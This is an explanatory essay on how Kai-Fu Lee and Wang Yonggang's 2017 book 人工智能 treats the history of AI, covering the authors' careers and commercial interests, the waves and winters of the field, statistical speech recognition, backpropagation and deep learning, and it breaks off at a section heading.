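# The history of AI in Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang's 人工智能 (2017)

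## The book, its two authors and who wrote what

*人工智能* (*Rengong zhineng*, "Artificial Intelligence") is a popular introduction to AI by Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang. Lee is a former speech-recognition researcher who founded the Beijing investment firm Sinovation Ventures (创新工场). Wang is a software engineer who worked for Google and then for Lee's firm. Cultural Development Press in Beijing published the book in May 2017. Reviewers and booksellers focused mostly on its material about the future of work and business, but it also contains a history of AI.

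A Malaysian public library catalogues Lee and Wang (2017), *Ren gong zhi neng = Artificial Intelligence*, as a 295-page volume with colour illustrations. The subtitle given in Goodreads' *人工智能* (2017) means roughly "Kai-Fu Lee on how AI is reshaping the future of individuals, business and society". The blurb there is for people with no training in the subject. It describes AI as already all around us and attempting translation, writing and painting, and raises the questions of whether we really know what AI is and whether we are ready to live with it.

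*Shaping a smart world* (Xing, 2017), a China Daily article, gives the fullest English account of the book's contents. Lee and Wang predict that AI will soon take over about half of today's jobs, those that need "less than five seconds of thinking". They expect at least half of all workers to find new positions working with machines, and they think unemployment will be less serious than many fear because new jobs will appear as simple ones go. They list tasks at which programs already outperform people, and they give a chapter to what AI cannot do: reasoning and abstraction across different fields, imagination, aesthetic judgement, human emotion and self-consciousness.

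It is harder to establish where the history fits in the book and how long it is, because the full text does not appear to be online and neither Xing nor Goodreads gives a table of contents. The publisher plainly did not sell the book on its history, since the subtitle and blurb are about the present and the future. Xing does not mention the field's past either. The history is probably there to support the forecasts, since readers who hear that AI has arrived will want to know why it did not arrive earlier.

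### Waves and winters

People in China and elsewhere usually divide the history of AI into waves and winters. An AI wave (热潮) is a period of high enthusiasm and funding, and an AI winter is a period when funding and confidence fall because researchers have not delivered what they promised.

Three weeks after the book came out, Shan Shiguang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences outlined the scheme at a conference in Beijing. According to the transcript in 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), Shan said that AI had risen and fallen twice and now seemed lucky enough to have entered a third wave, one very closely linked to deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units, by using examples to adjust the strength of the connections. Shan then asked the panel whether deep learning was the final answer to general AI or whether researchers needed another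 approach.

In a Chinese-language magazine issue from 2017, the consultancy Roland Berger wrote that the earlier waves of AI ended because the technology was hard to scale up or apply, so enthusiasm soon faded. The magazine's writers thought deep learning would probably avoid another winter because internet companies had already built it into search, translation and voice assistants. They also cited the view of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that it would remain useful in many areas even if it stopped improving. This argument is stronger than a promise of progress because it rests on products already in use. Funding could still fall, though, because investors can put too much money into a useful technology too.

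The count of two rises and falls was still in use in 2026, when a popular history from 清华大学出版社 (Tsinghua University Press) placed both within roughly the first forty years of the field, from the late 1940s to the late 1980s.

A history built on waves and winters has a weakness, because they measure money and mood, and research does not always follow them. In an essay of about 2017 for the Chinese outlet 视觉求索, an AI researcher made the related point that AI split from the 1980s into several disciplines that developed separately. According to the researcher, most of these disciplines dropped the previous thirty years' methods, which relied on logic and heuristic search (trying the most promising options first, by rules of thumb), and turned to probability and statistics. The people who stayed with the older methods, including the builders of expert systems (programs that reason from rules written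 down by human specialists), had mostly retired or died by the time of the essay. If that is right, a discipline no longer called AI could have done well during an AI winter. Lee's own field, statistical speech recognition, is a plausible case. It belongs on the newer side of the split because it involves choosing the most probable sequence of words for a sound, with probabilities estimated from recordings and text.

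Lee also has a different set of waves, which is easy to confuse with the historical ones. In a talk at Tsinghua University, reported by 清华大学苏世民书院 (the university's Schwarzman College), Lee described four application waves: internet AI, business AI, perception AI and autonomous AI. These sort the uses of AI, from website recommendations to self-driving cars, rather than periods between winters. A similar scheme already existed when the book came out. Four days before the publication date on Goodreads, Lee gave a speech in Beijing that divided AI's possible development into three stages. 创新工场 (2017) summarised them as online data and its spread into services for businesses, then data gathered through sensors, then full automation. The Chinese terms do not clearly distinguish the schemes. Shan called a historical wave a 热潮 and the college used 浪潮 for Lee's applications, but the summary of Lee's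 speech also uses 浪潮 for the current boom.

### Two careers

Lee received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with a thesis on Sphinx, a speech recogniser, and then worked mostly in management. According to the biography on Edge, a website that publishes scientists and writers, Lee was at Apple from 1990 to 1996, most recently as vice president of its Interactive Media Group, and then at the computer maker Silicon Graphics until 1998. At Microsoft, from 1998 to 2005, Lee founded the Beijing research laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia. Lee ran Google's business in Greater China from 2005 to 2009, then left to start Sinovation, which funds AI companies. In August 2026, Lee was chairman of Sinovation and chief executive of 01.AI, a developer of large AI models that Lee founded in 2023, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still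 Do?* (2026).

Xing credits Lee with three decades of AI research after the doctorate, which is generous. In *This is why China has the edge in Artificial Intelligence*, on Sinovation's blog, Lee claims less, calling AI a technology "which I researched academically in the 1980s". The difference affects how to read the book's history. Lee was a working researcher in the 1980s and can report on that decade's speech recognition from experience. For the founding of the field in the 1950s, Lee relied on other people's accounts, and deep learning became prominent when Lee was already an investor.

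Wang's career is less well known. The firm's Chinese biography, 创新工场's *王咏刚*, describes a Peking University graduate who spent more than ten years at Google as a staff engineer and senior technical manager. Wang's projects there included desktop search, product search and the animated drawings on Google's home page. Wang also worked on two projects closer to the history of AI: Google's Pinyin input method, which turns Chinese typed in Latin letters into characters, and the knowledge graph, which stores facts about people, places and things and the relations between them.

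At Sinovation, Wang became executive dean of the AI Institute, the firm's in-house engineering and training arm. The English biography in Sinovation Ventures' *人工智能工程院* says that AInnovation, the company Wang co-founded to sell AI to businesses, was spun off from the institute. Wang also started DeeCamp, a non-profit camp that trains students in deep learning. Neither biography is dated, so Wang's current role is unclear from them. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) calls Wang a "tech writer" and the 2017 book a primer, but names no other work by Wang.

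Neither man's biography mentions research on neural networks. Wang gained practical knowledge of deep learning through his institute and training camp, and Lee met its leading scientists as an investor. On this evidence, neither was writing about his own laboratory work in the history's account of the third wave.

### Who wrote what

The subtitle names only Lee. The library catalogue lists Lee as the main author and Wang under "related names", though it also labels Wang "author". Edge includes *Artificial Intelligence* in a list of Lee's best-selling Chinese books without mentioning Wang. Xing credits both, introducing quotations from the book with "they write" in 2017 and calling it "co-written" in 2018.

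These sources contain no account of which author wrote which parts. One may well exist in the preface, the afterword or the copyright page, or in an interview from the launch, but none has been found. It is also not known whether any first-person passages in the book are attributed to Lee or Wang.

The two men's job titles do not establish who wrote what. "Tech writer" could suggest that Wang did the drafting and Lee supplied the ideas and the famous name, a fairly common arrangement when a busy executive has a co-author. Lee was also Wang's superior. In its report of the April 2017 speech, Sinovation calls Lee head of the AI Institute, where Wang was executive dean. But a subordinate may write all of a book, write half of it, or only check the technical parts.

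The subject of a passage is a somewhat better clue to who wrote it, but still a weak one. If the book has a first-person memory of speech research in the 1980s, the memory must be Lee's, though anyone could have written the sentences. A passage that explains statistical methods without such a memory doesn't show which man wrote it, because Wang knew a related problem from the Pinyin input method. Many Chinese characters share a sound, so the program has to guess from context which one the typist means, much as a speech recogniser has to guess which words a speaker has said.

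Xing's 2017 article allows one small comparison between Lee alone and the joint text. Asked whether AI will make more people unemployed, Lee answers that it inevitably will. In the book, Lee and Wang write that the problem will not be as serious as many have feared. The two positions are compatible, since simple jobs can disappear while new ones appear, but the emphasis differs. Wang may have softened the text, or Lee may equally have spoken more bluntly than he wrote. One contrast in a newspaper is not enough to tell which, so it is sensible to attribute the book's history to both men and to treat Lee as a witness only to events he took part in.

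### The authors' commercial interest

Both authors worked for a firm that made money from AI. Lee set up Sinovation's AI Institute in the autumn of 2016, according to 财新's *李开复(Kai-fu Lee)*, a profile by the Chinese business publisher Caixin. In the last week of April 2017, days before the book came out, Lee told scientists at the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing how to found AI companies. *Li Kaifu bets big on AI* (Fuchs, 2017), an interview conducted that week for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents Lee as an investor for whom AI was the most "profitable" technology in China.

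The financial interest was large. In a biography from before September 2018, Edge put the capital managed by Sinovation (创新工场) at nearly $2 billion. Looking back on 2017, Sinovation reported that six of its portfolio companies had newly passed a valuation of $1 billion. In the same account, it said it had planned to raise $300 million to $400 million for its next fund. A big pension fund offered $100 million on the day of the first meeting, a Spanish bank offered the same, and Sinovation turned part of the money away and cancelled the rest of the trip. The firm attributed this to its past returns, investors' confidence in China and their positive attitude towards AI. A book that made more people think well of AI's prospects was therefore good for Sinovation's business, whether or not Lee and Wang wrote it for that purpose.

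Some of Lee's forecasts overlap with Sinovation's investments. Lee told Xing that the most promising fields were self-driving cars, finance, machine translation and computer-aided diagnosis, and Edge's biography lists autonomous vehicles among the areas where Sinovation had invested early. An investor who backs what he believes in would show the same overlap, so it is not a sign of bad faith. In the book's history of AI, the account of the third wave is the part most open to influence from the authors' interest, because investors had lost money on AI before and anyone raising a fund in 2017 needed a convincing reason why they would not lose it again.

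Like Lee and Wang, Li Yanhong, the founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, had something to sell. Xing describes his *Intelligence Revolution*, published in April 2017, as crammed with Baidu's products and its plans for the next big market, but makes no such complaint about Lee and Wang. Lee's conference speech that April was also more than salesmanship. He urged scientists not to join or start companies just because there was money in it, preferred that they license their technology or release it openly, and called deep learning only the first step for AI.

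## The first two waves and the AI winters

Before the boom in which Lee and Wang wrote, AI had twice attracted and then lost a great deal of funding and confidence. It is unconfirmed which people, machines and dates the book includes from those decades, or how it explains the end of each wave. A history by Lee might well tie the first wave to the Turing test and the second to speech recognition, his own field. The Turing test would be a conventional choice, but speech recognition would be unusual because most histories of AI in the 1980s focus on expert systems. Focusing on speech recognition instead would also change the explanation of why funding fell.

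### Turing's test and the Dartmouth summer

The British mathematician Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in the journal *Mind* in October 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer because neither "machine" nor "think" has a clear definition, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. If the interrogator cannot reliably tell, Turing saw no good reason to deny that the machine thinks. Oregon State University's *A Brief History of AI* fairly calls this a thought experiment, since Turing was not setting engineers a task.

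Popular accounts of the Turing test often get the details wrong. According to lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, Turing forecast that a machine in 2000 might have a 30% chance of passing as human in a five-minute conversation with a non-expert. *人工智能发展历程*, a page from the Chinese cloud-computing company 天翼云, turns this forecast into a pass mark that Turing never set, saying that a machine has human intelligence if it leaves more than 30% of its testers unsure. Even *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年*, a survey by the Tsinghua University computer scientist Tang Jie (2020), misdates the test to 1954, the year Turing died.

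An anonymous blog post, *The Documentary of artificial intelligence* (2021), begins its account of the first wave with the Turing test, then turns to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it using a list of keywords and rules for turning a typed sentence into a reply. If a user typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA could ask how long they had been unhappy, without any model of what unhappiness is. This account represents the period badly, because few researchers in the 1950s and 1960s were trying to pass Turing's test. Most wrote programs that proved theorems, played board games or solved puzzles.

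The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The economist 朱 (Zhu Jiaming, 2026) reconstructs the workshop in *AI歷史的重要里程碑* from the proposal and the participants' notes. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon signed the proposal on 31 August 1955. They asked for two months and ten people, and conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a significant advance on at least one problem in a single summer.

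The workshop opened on 18 June 1956 and lasted eight weeks. McCarthy later listed 47 attendees, but only he, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. It had no formal programme and produced no joint result. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the strongest work, the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. One of its proofs was more elegant than theirs, but the other attendees received the program coolly. Solomonoff later thought the project had not been very inspiring, and listed among its benefits learning how low the level of thinking in the field was. A history that presents Dartmouth as the birth of AI is therefore right that it named the field and brought together its early researchers, but rather overstates its scientific results.

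### Promises and the first winter

Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 a magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. *人工智慧 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of study notes by tobytoy, includes all four predictions without naming who made them, and adds that IBM's Deep Blue did beat the chess champion in 1997.

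The early programs gave some grounds for optimism. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, written with J. C. Shaw in 1957, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and chose a step that would narrow the gap. They hoped this one method would work for logic, puzzles and language. It failed on larger problems because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences. A faster computer helps very little against such growth. 天翼云 gives two examples of the disappointments that followed: programs could not prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous, and machine translation produced laughable results.

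Historians also blame the book *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. A perceptron with two inputs multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. If each input is either 0 or 1, no choice of weights and threshold makes the perceptron output "yes" when exactly one input is 1 and "no" otherwise. Both weights must be greater than *t* for either input alone to produce a "yes", and *t* must be zero or more to produce a "no" when both inputs are 0. The two weights then add up to more than *t*, so the perceptron also outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1.

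A second layer of units does avoid the problem. According to Zhu, Minsky and Papert pointed out that several layers might overcome the limits, but readers missed the distinction. This account is too generous to them, since they wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, the extension to many layers would be sterile. Work on neural networks nearly stopped for more than ten years. *Perceptrons* cannot explain the whole winter, though, because most of the money in AI was going to the logical and symbolic programs that Minsky favoured, which his theorem did not affect.

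In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill damaged those programs with a review of AI that he finished in July 1972. Zhu correctly says that the Science Research Council ordered the review, though some histories name Parliament. The Council was the public body that funded the research, and it published the review in 1973. Lighthill sorted AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a middle category of robots and general intelligence meant to connect the other two. He found that the middle category had mostly failed to deliver what its researchers promised. The Council then cut its support heavily.

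According to Zhu, the effect of Lighthill's report spread quickly to the United States and brought on a winter from 1974 to 1980. This overstates Lighthill's importance, because American funders had other reasons, some of which predated his report. In 1966 a government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and support for it collapsed. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. DARPA, the department's research agency, also declined to follow up its five-year speech-understanding programme when it ended in 1976, although Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, had met the target of recognising about 1,000 words. Lee joined the Carnegie Mellon speech group, which had been through this first winter, as a student in the 1980s.

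### Expert systems and the second winter

In the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. They filled it with chemists' knowledge instead of seeking a general method of reasoning. Later expert systems stored this kind of knowledge in hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, looked for rules whose conditions matched the case, added their conclusions to the known facts, and repeated this until it reached an answer.

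The approach suited narrow fields in which specialists could explain their reasoning, such as diagnosing infections or prospecting for minerals, and in the 1980s companies paid for it. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would carry out logical inference on many processors at once. Britain and the United States responded with large programmes, partly from fear of falling behind. By 1992 the Japanese researchers had working machines, but few customers wanted them because ordinary processors had become much faster.

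The phrase "AI winter" dates from a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. Roger Schank and Minsky, who had both lived through the 1970s, warned business people there that enthusiasm was out of control and that disappointment would certainly follow. Historians who write of an AI winter in 1974 are therefore using a term coined ten years later.

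Zhu dates the second winter from 1987 to 1993 and attributes it to problems with expert systems and hardware. Expert systems were expensive to build and maintain, because human specialists had to supply every rule, and they failed completely on cases just outside their subject. Many AI programmers used the language Lisp, and several firms sold expensive computers designed to run it. Zhu says personal computers from Apple and IBM destroyed that market, but general-purpose workstations, which soon ran Lisp well at a much lower price, did at least as much damage. The Lisp machine business would probably have collapsed even if expert systems had been better.

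### How many waves?

Counting three waves is common in East Asia. Tang does so, and Hitachi's *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ*, an interview with the Japanese scholar Nishigaki Toru, also asks why the "third AI boom" happened. Sources agree much less on when the waves begin and end. KDnuggets' *The Birth of AI and The First AI Hype Cycle* (2018) ends the first cycle in 1982, when the second wave was already under way in other accounts. Another slide from the National University of Singapore uses overlapping periods instead of waves.

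| Account | How it divides the decades before the third wave |
|---|---|
| Zhu | Winters in 1974–80 and 1987–93 |
| tobytoy | Golden age 1956–74, low point 1974–80, renewed prosperity 1980–93 |
| Tang | Waves in the 1960s and from about 1980, with a winter of nearly ten years between them; steady growth in the 1990s |
| KDnuggets | A first hype cycle from 1950 to 1982, then a resurgence |
| National University of Singapore | Early enthusiasm 1952–69, trouble with complexity 1966–73, knowledge-based systems 1969–79, industry from 1980, return of neural networks from 1986, AI as a science from 1987 |

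Zhu counts 1987 to 1993 as a winter, while tobytoy treats those years as part of a boom. Tang counts three waves but only one winter, and adds in a footnote that it is hard to say what a real winter is, though expectations did fall in the 1970s. The writers disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhu looks at money and reputation, while Tang looks at research, which was productive in the late 1980s and 1990s. Work from that period included Judea Pearl's research on probability, new methods for training networks of several layers, and statistical learning.

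The 2017 book would not be wrong merely because it counts three waves or dates a boundary a few years differently from another history. Its choice of what is central to each wave matters more. Tang's second wave includes knowledge bases, new kinds of logic, robots and a program that beat the world champion at backgammon, but not speech recognition. The popular history from 清华大学出版社 calls the field's first forty years an age of judgement by rules, which fits even less well with a second wave built on statistics.

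### Statistical speech recognition and Sphinx

Speech recognition was hard for rule-writers because people do not pronounce a word the same way twice, and in running speech the words blur together. In the 1970s James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write down what experts know about sounds and treated recognition as a calculation of probabilities. Given a recording, the program looks for the word sequence *W* that is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

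P(*W* | sound) = P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(sound).

The recording is the same for every candidate sequence of words *W*, so P(sound) doesn't affect the ranking. The program only has to find the *W* that maximises P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*). P(sound | *W*), the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. P(*W*), the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words.

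A speaker might say "it was a" and then something that could be either "grey day" or "grade A". The numbers here are invented.

| *W* | P(sound \| *W*) | P(*W*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| grade A | 0.006 | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 |
| grey day | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 0.0000012 |

"Grade A" matches the sound better, by 1.5 to 1. But after "it was a", people say "grey day" six times as often as "grade A", so multiplying the two probabilities for each phrase favours "grey day" by 4 to 1. If the speaker had been discussing eggs, a language model that took account of the subject could have reversed the result.

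Programs estimate both quantities from examples. They build the language model by counting how often one word follows another in a large body of text. Researchers of the period used hidden Markov models for the acoustic model, representing each speech sound as a short chain of states. Each state has a probability of passing to the next and a probability of producing each kind of sound slice, where a slice lasts a few hundredths of a second. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit the recordings as well as possible, so nobody has to write rules for how Americans pronounce vowels.

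Lee did not invent this method. Sphinx, the subject of Lee's 1988 thesis, applied it to three difficulties at once: continuous speech without pauses between words, a large vocabulary, and speakers whose voices the system had never heard. In a 1990 overview, Lee, Hsiao-Wuen Hon and Raj Reddy reported results on a test of queries about naval ships, with a vocabulary of 997 words. When any word could follow any other, Sphinx got 71% of words right. It got 94% right with a grammar that left the equivalent of about 60 choices at each point, and 96% with about 20 choices. These results were impressive for the time, but even at 96% Sphinx got one word in 25 wrong, within a small and artificial subject. The gap between 71% and 96% also shows how much its accuracy depended on P(*W*). The introduction to *Ep. 12* (2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview, describes Lee as a pioneer in using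 machine learning to advance speech recognition, and Sphinx supports that description.

Speech recognition arguably deserves a large place in a history of AI. It is probably the clearest example of researchers abandoning hand-written rules for probabilities learned from data, a change that also prepared the way for deep learning. The Singapore slides follow a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who use speech recognition to illustrate how AI became a science after 1987.

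Speech recognition, however, fits the dates badly as the centre of the second wave. Lee finished the thesis in 1988, a year into the second winter by Zhu's dating, and DARPA was paying for the work. Statistical speech research grew while expert-system companies were failing. Many expert systems did their narrow jobs well enough, but their owners could not afford to keep the rules up to date, and the makers of Lisp machines lost their customers to cheaper hardware. A reader who knew the 1980s only through speech would naturally suppose instead that the wave ended because recognisers made too many mistakes, and that more data and faster computers would have saved it. The expert-system story was more useful to someone deciding whether to invest in AI in 2017, though less comfortable for an investor to tell.

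## Deep learning and the third wave

Lee also attributes the third wave to more data and faster computers. He explains this most fully in a letter recommending Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. 量子位 (2019), a Chinese technology site, printed the letter after Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun won. According to Lee, Hinton's ideas of the 1980s came too early because researchers lacked the data and computing power to make them work on real problems. Lee's 1988 thesis used the largest speech database of its day, about 100 megabytes. Thirty years later, the best speech recognisers learned from 100 terabytes, a million times as much, and networks with many layers kept improving as the data grew.

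Lee and Wang may have condensed this explanation into the formula "deep learning + big data = artificial intelligence", but that wording is unconfirmed, as is whether the book claims that no new AI winter would follow. Lee, an investor, evidently believed in the technology but still expected investors to lose money on it. 创新工场 reported that in an interview at Davos, probably in January 2018, he predicted that an AI bubble would burst by the end of the year and that some companies would go bankrupt for lack of money. The boom continued for years after that.

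The letter also shows that Lee had more direct experience with neural networks than the official biographies suggest. At Carnegie Mellon, from 1983, Lee took Hinton's classes and worked with Hinton's group on neural networks for speech. Lee therefore witnessed the early part of this history, but is also an open admirer of Hinton, its main figure.

### How a layered network learns

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, as a perceptron does. It then applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative number with zero, rather than reducing it to "yes" or "no", and passes the result to the next layer. Without such a rule, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, and the network would have the same limits as the perceptron.

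For a photograph, the inputs are the pixels' brightness values and the outputs are scores for labels such as "cat" or "sunset". In supervised learning, people have already labeled each training photograph. The program measures how far the network's scores are from that label, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next photographs.

The hard part is finding out how much each weight contributed to the error, especially a weight several layers back from the output. Backpropagation is a way of calculating this. Take a toy network with one input *x*, one unit *h* in the middle and one output *y*, where *h* = *a* × *x* and *y* = *b* × *h*. Let *x* be 2, *a* be 0.3 and *b* be 1, and let the right output be 1. Then *h* and *y* are both 0.6, so the output is 0.4 too low. If the error is half the square of that difference, the rate at which it changes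 with each weight is

for *b*: (*y* − 1) × *h* = −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24

for *a*: (*y* − 1) × *b* × *x* = −0.4 × 1 × 2 = −0.8.

The weight *a* affects the output only through *b*, so *b* appears in the second line. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. If the program raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its rate, *a* becomes 0.38, *b* becomes 1.024, and the output rises from 0.6 to about 0.78. In a larger network, the program starts at the output and works back, reusing at each layer the results from the layer after it. This makes the method practical for millions of weights.

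Researchers test a network on photographs it has never processed, because one that had only memorised its training photographs would be useless. In Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), Bengio explains that units in deeper layers tend to respond to more abstract things. A unit that responds to desks, for example, can help a later layer to recognise an office. Programmers also build in some assumptions. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, are structured so that their output depends less on where an object is in the picture.

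### From backpropagation to ImageNet

David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous with their 1986 paper in *Nature*, but they were not the first to find it. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the general calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had applied it to neural networks by 1982. Of these five, Lee names only Rumelhart and Hinton in his letter.

Lee makes a more serious error in the letter when he writes that "simplified versions of neural networks" replaced expert systems, and counts the hidden Markov models in Sphinx among these networks. Mathematicians developed hidden Markov models separately in the 1960s, and Baker and Jelinek were using them for speech ten years before the *Nature* paper. Lee merges two rival lines of research into one led by Hinton. He is also too gloomy about the 1990s, when banks were already using LeCun's convolutional networks to read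 handwritten cheques.

Most researchers did lose interest, however. Many believed that training would get stuck at a setting of the weights that no small change could improve, even though much better settings existed. Bengio's group later found that in a large network most such settings are nearly as good as the best one. But networks with more than two or three layers had often failed in practice.

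In 2006 Hinton's group in Toronto, followed by Bengio's in Montreal, found a way round this. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, to capture the patterns in its input, and used its output to train the next. They then adjusted the whole network with labelled examples. In *深度学习: 方法及应用* (2016), the Chinese edition of their survey, Li Deng and Dong Yu date deep learning as a research area from 2006 and list a series of workshops that followed, including one on speech recognition in 2009.

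A result from a 2012 contest convinced everyone else. The contest was based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. They could offer five labels for each picture, and an answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Researchers were used to small annual gains in the contest, but this network made 42% fewer errors than the runner-up, close to the 40% in Lee's letter.

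Lee presents the victory of 2012 as the result of Hinton's discovery in the mid-2000s, but the winning network did not use the layer-by-layer method. Krizhevsky's team trained all its layers together by backpropagation, using labelled photographs and graphics processors, the chips that draw images in video games. The team also changed what each unit calculates and added random noise to the signals during training, two recent refinements that Bengio describes. The work of 2006 mattered mainly because it led more people to try deep networks again. Lee's choice of a vision contest as the turning point is also odd for a speech researcher, since speech recognition was the first field in which deep learning reached products on a large scale.

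### Is deep learning plus big data AI?

The formula is wrong as a definition. The best-known Chinese objection of the time comes from Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote the long 2017 essay in 视觉求索. Zhu divides AI into six fields: vision, language, reasoning, robotics, machine learning, and a combined field of game theory and ethics. Deep learning is a fashionable school within machine learning, so equating it with AI leaves out the other five fields and the rest of machine learning.

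Zhu's deeper complaint is that each deep network needs a huge amount of data to learn one narrow task, such as recognising faces, and is of little use for any other. Zhu calls this "big data for small tasks" and wants the reverse. The essay's example is a wild crow in Japan that could not crack a nut. The crow learned to drop nuts on a road for cars to crush, then moved to a pedestrian crossing, where it waited for the lights to stop the traffic before eating. It learned this without millions of labelled examples, and one serious mistake would have killed it. Zhu compares chatbots, by contrast, to parrots, which repeat phrases without connecting them to the world.

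Zhu's laboratory tried to build a program that worked more like the crow. The program learned a task, such as shovelling earth, from an example and then had to choose a tool from a new set of objects. It picked a shovel if there was one, and among household objects it chose a pan and then a cup. It also worked out where to hold each tool and how to move it. This is good evidence that a program can learn what a tool is for from very little data, but weaker evidence that the approach would extend to the rest of AI, because the researchers had supplied much of what the program knew about space, physics and causation.

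The essay also describes one way a winter can begin. In 2015 DARPA held a contest in California for robots that could drive a car, open doors and close valves in a mock disaster. The robots looked impressive, but people were remotely controlling nearly all their movements. According to Zhu, outsiders, including members of Congress, concluded that researchers had solved the problem and could leave the rest to companies, while specialists knew the research needed much more money. A major American robotics programme then failed to get approval. If Zhu's account is right, a field can lose its funding because people think it has succeeded, and a formula as confident as the one attributed to Lee and Wang would make that more likely.

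There is still a good case for the simplification. Lee and Wang wrote for readers with no training, who would mostly encounter AI in speech recognition, face recognition or translation, and those products did depend on deep learning and large amounts of data. Zhu concedes that the parrot's kind of intelligence may work commercially in particular applications. A survey of six fields would have been less useful to a reader wondering what would happen to their job. The formula would have been quite accurate if its right-hand side had been "the present AI boom".

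Lee did not consistently equate AI with deep learning. His 2020 slides, *The Era of AI*, present AI as a toolbox containing deep learning and seven other methods, including decision trees and reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward. Specialists have not agreed on a definition of AI. The computer scientist Li Guojie writes in *人工智能到底是一门什么学问?* (2025) that the boundaries of AI keep widening and that researchers still dispute what kind of discipline it is.

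### What the formula leaves out

Computing power is the most obvious omission from the book's formula. The technologist and investor Zhang (2017), in *The Essence of AI and its Opportunities*, listed three terms: algorithm, computing power and big data. Bengio credits graphics processors with an immediate tenfold increase in speed, which cut two months of training to about six days. A policy proposal in the Chinese journal 科技导报 (2016) compared the boom with the excitement about neural networks in 1986 and identified real big data and powerful servers as the difference. The book's formula probably omits computing power for brevity, since Lee's letter mentions computing throughout.

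The omission matters more when people draw conclusions from the formula. In the Tsinghua talk where he set out the four application waves, Lee offered another equation, "largest market = most data = best AI", as a reason for China's success, according to 清华大学苏世民书院. That follows only if data is what limits AI. If computing power or ideas are scarcer, the country with the most customers has no special advantage. Lee himself listed expensive computing among AI's limitations in the same talk.

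The formula also presents deep learning as a finished invention to which one adds data. But the refinements that helped Krizhevsky's team in 2012 were new, and researchers have kept changing the methods since. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. If Kaplan is right, the formula should also include better algorithms, though he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

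The book's remaining omission is learning without human labels, which Lee discussed in a March 2023 talk reported by 创新工场. He divided recent AI into two periods. AI 1.0 centred on convolutional networks for vision. Companies had to pay people to collect and label data for each use, and the resulting data sets and models were isolated from one another. In AI 2.0, developers train one large model on an enormous amount of unlabelled data and then adapt it to many tasks.

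Lee compares this training to reading nine chapters of a book, guessing the tenth and checking the guess against the real one. In practice, a language model usually predicts the next word or part of a word. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and backpropagation can adjust the weights as before. Earlier language models in speech recognition, Lee's own field, also estimated which word would come next, but by counting. The breakthrough of 2006 had also relied on unlabelled data for most of its training.

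This revision partly answers Zhu. Large models use big data for many tasks, a combination not among the essay's options. Zhu was right that the separate fields of AI would merge, but much of the merging came through deep learning, which Zhu distrusted.

Lee's 2023 account also changes the commercial history of the third wave. In the Turing Award letter, Lee cites four Chinese computer-vision companies, together worth about $12 billion, as a result of the ImageNet victory. In 2023 he says that AI 1.0 had not truly succeeded as a business and that most of its companies had lost money for years. Both statements can be true, because valuations reflect what investors hope for. But readers of the 2017 book would have been misled if they took high valuations as proof that the third wave had escaped the problems of the first two. Lee also had a new commercial interest in 2023, the year his company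 01.AI was founded.

### What AI could not do

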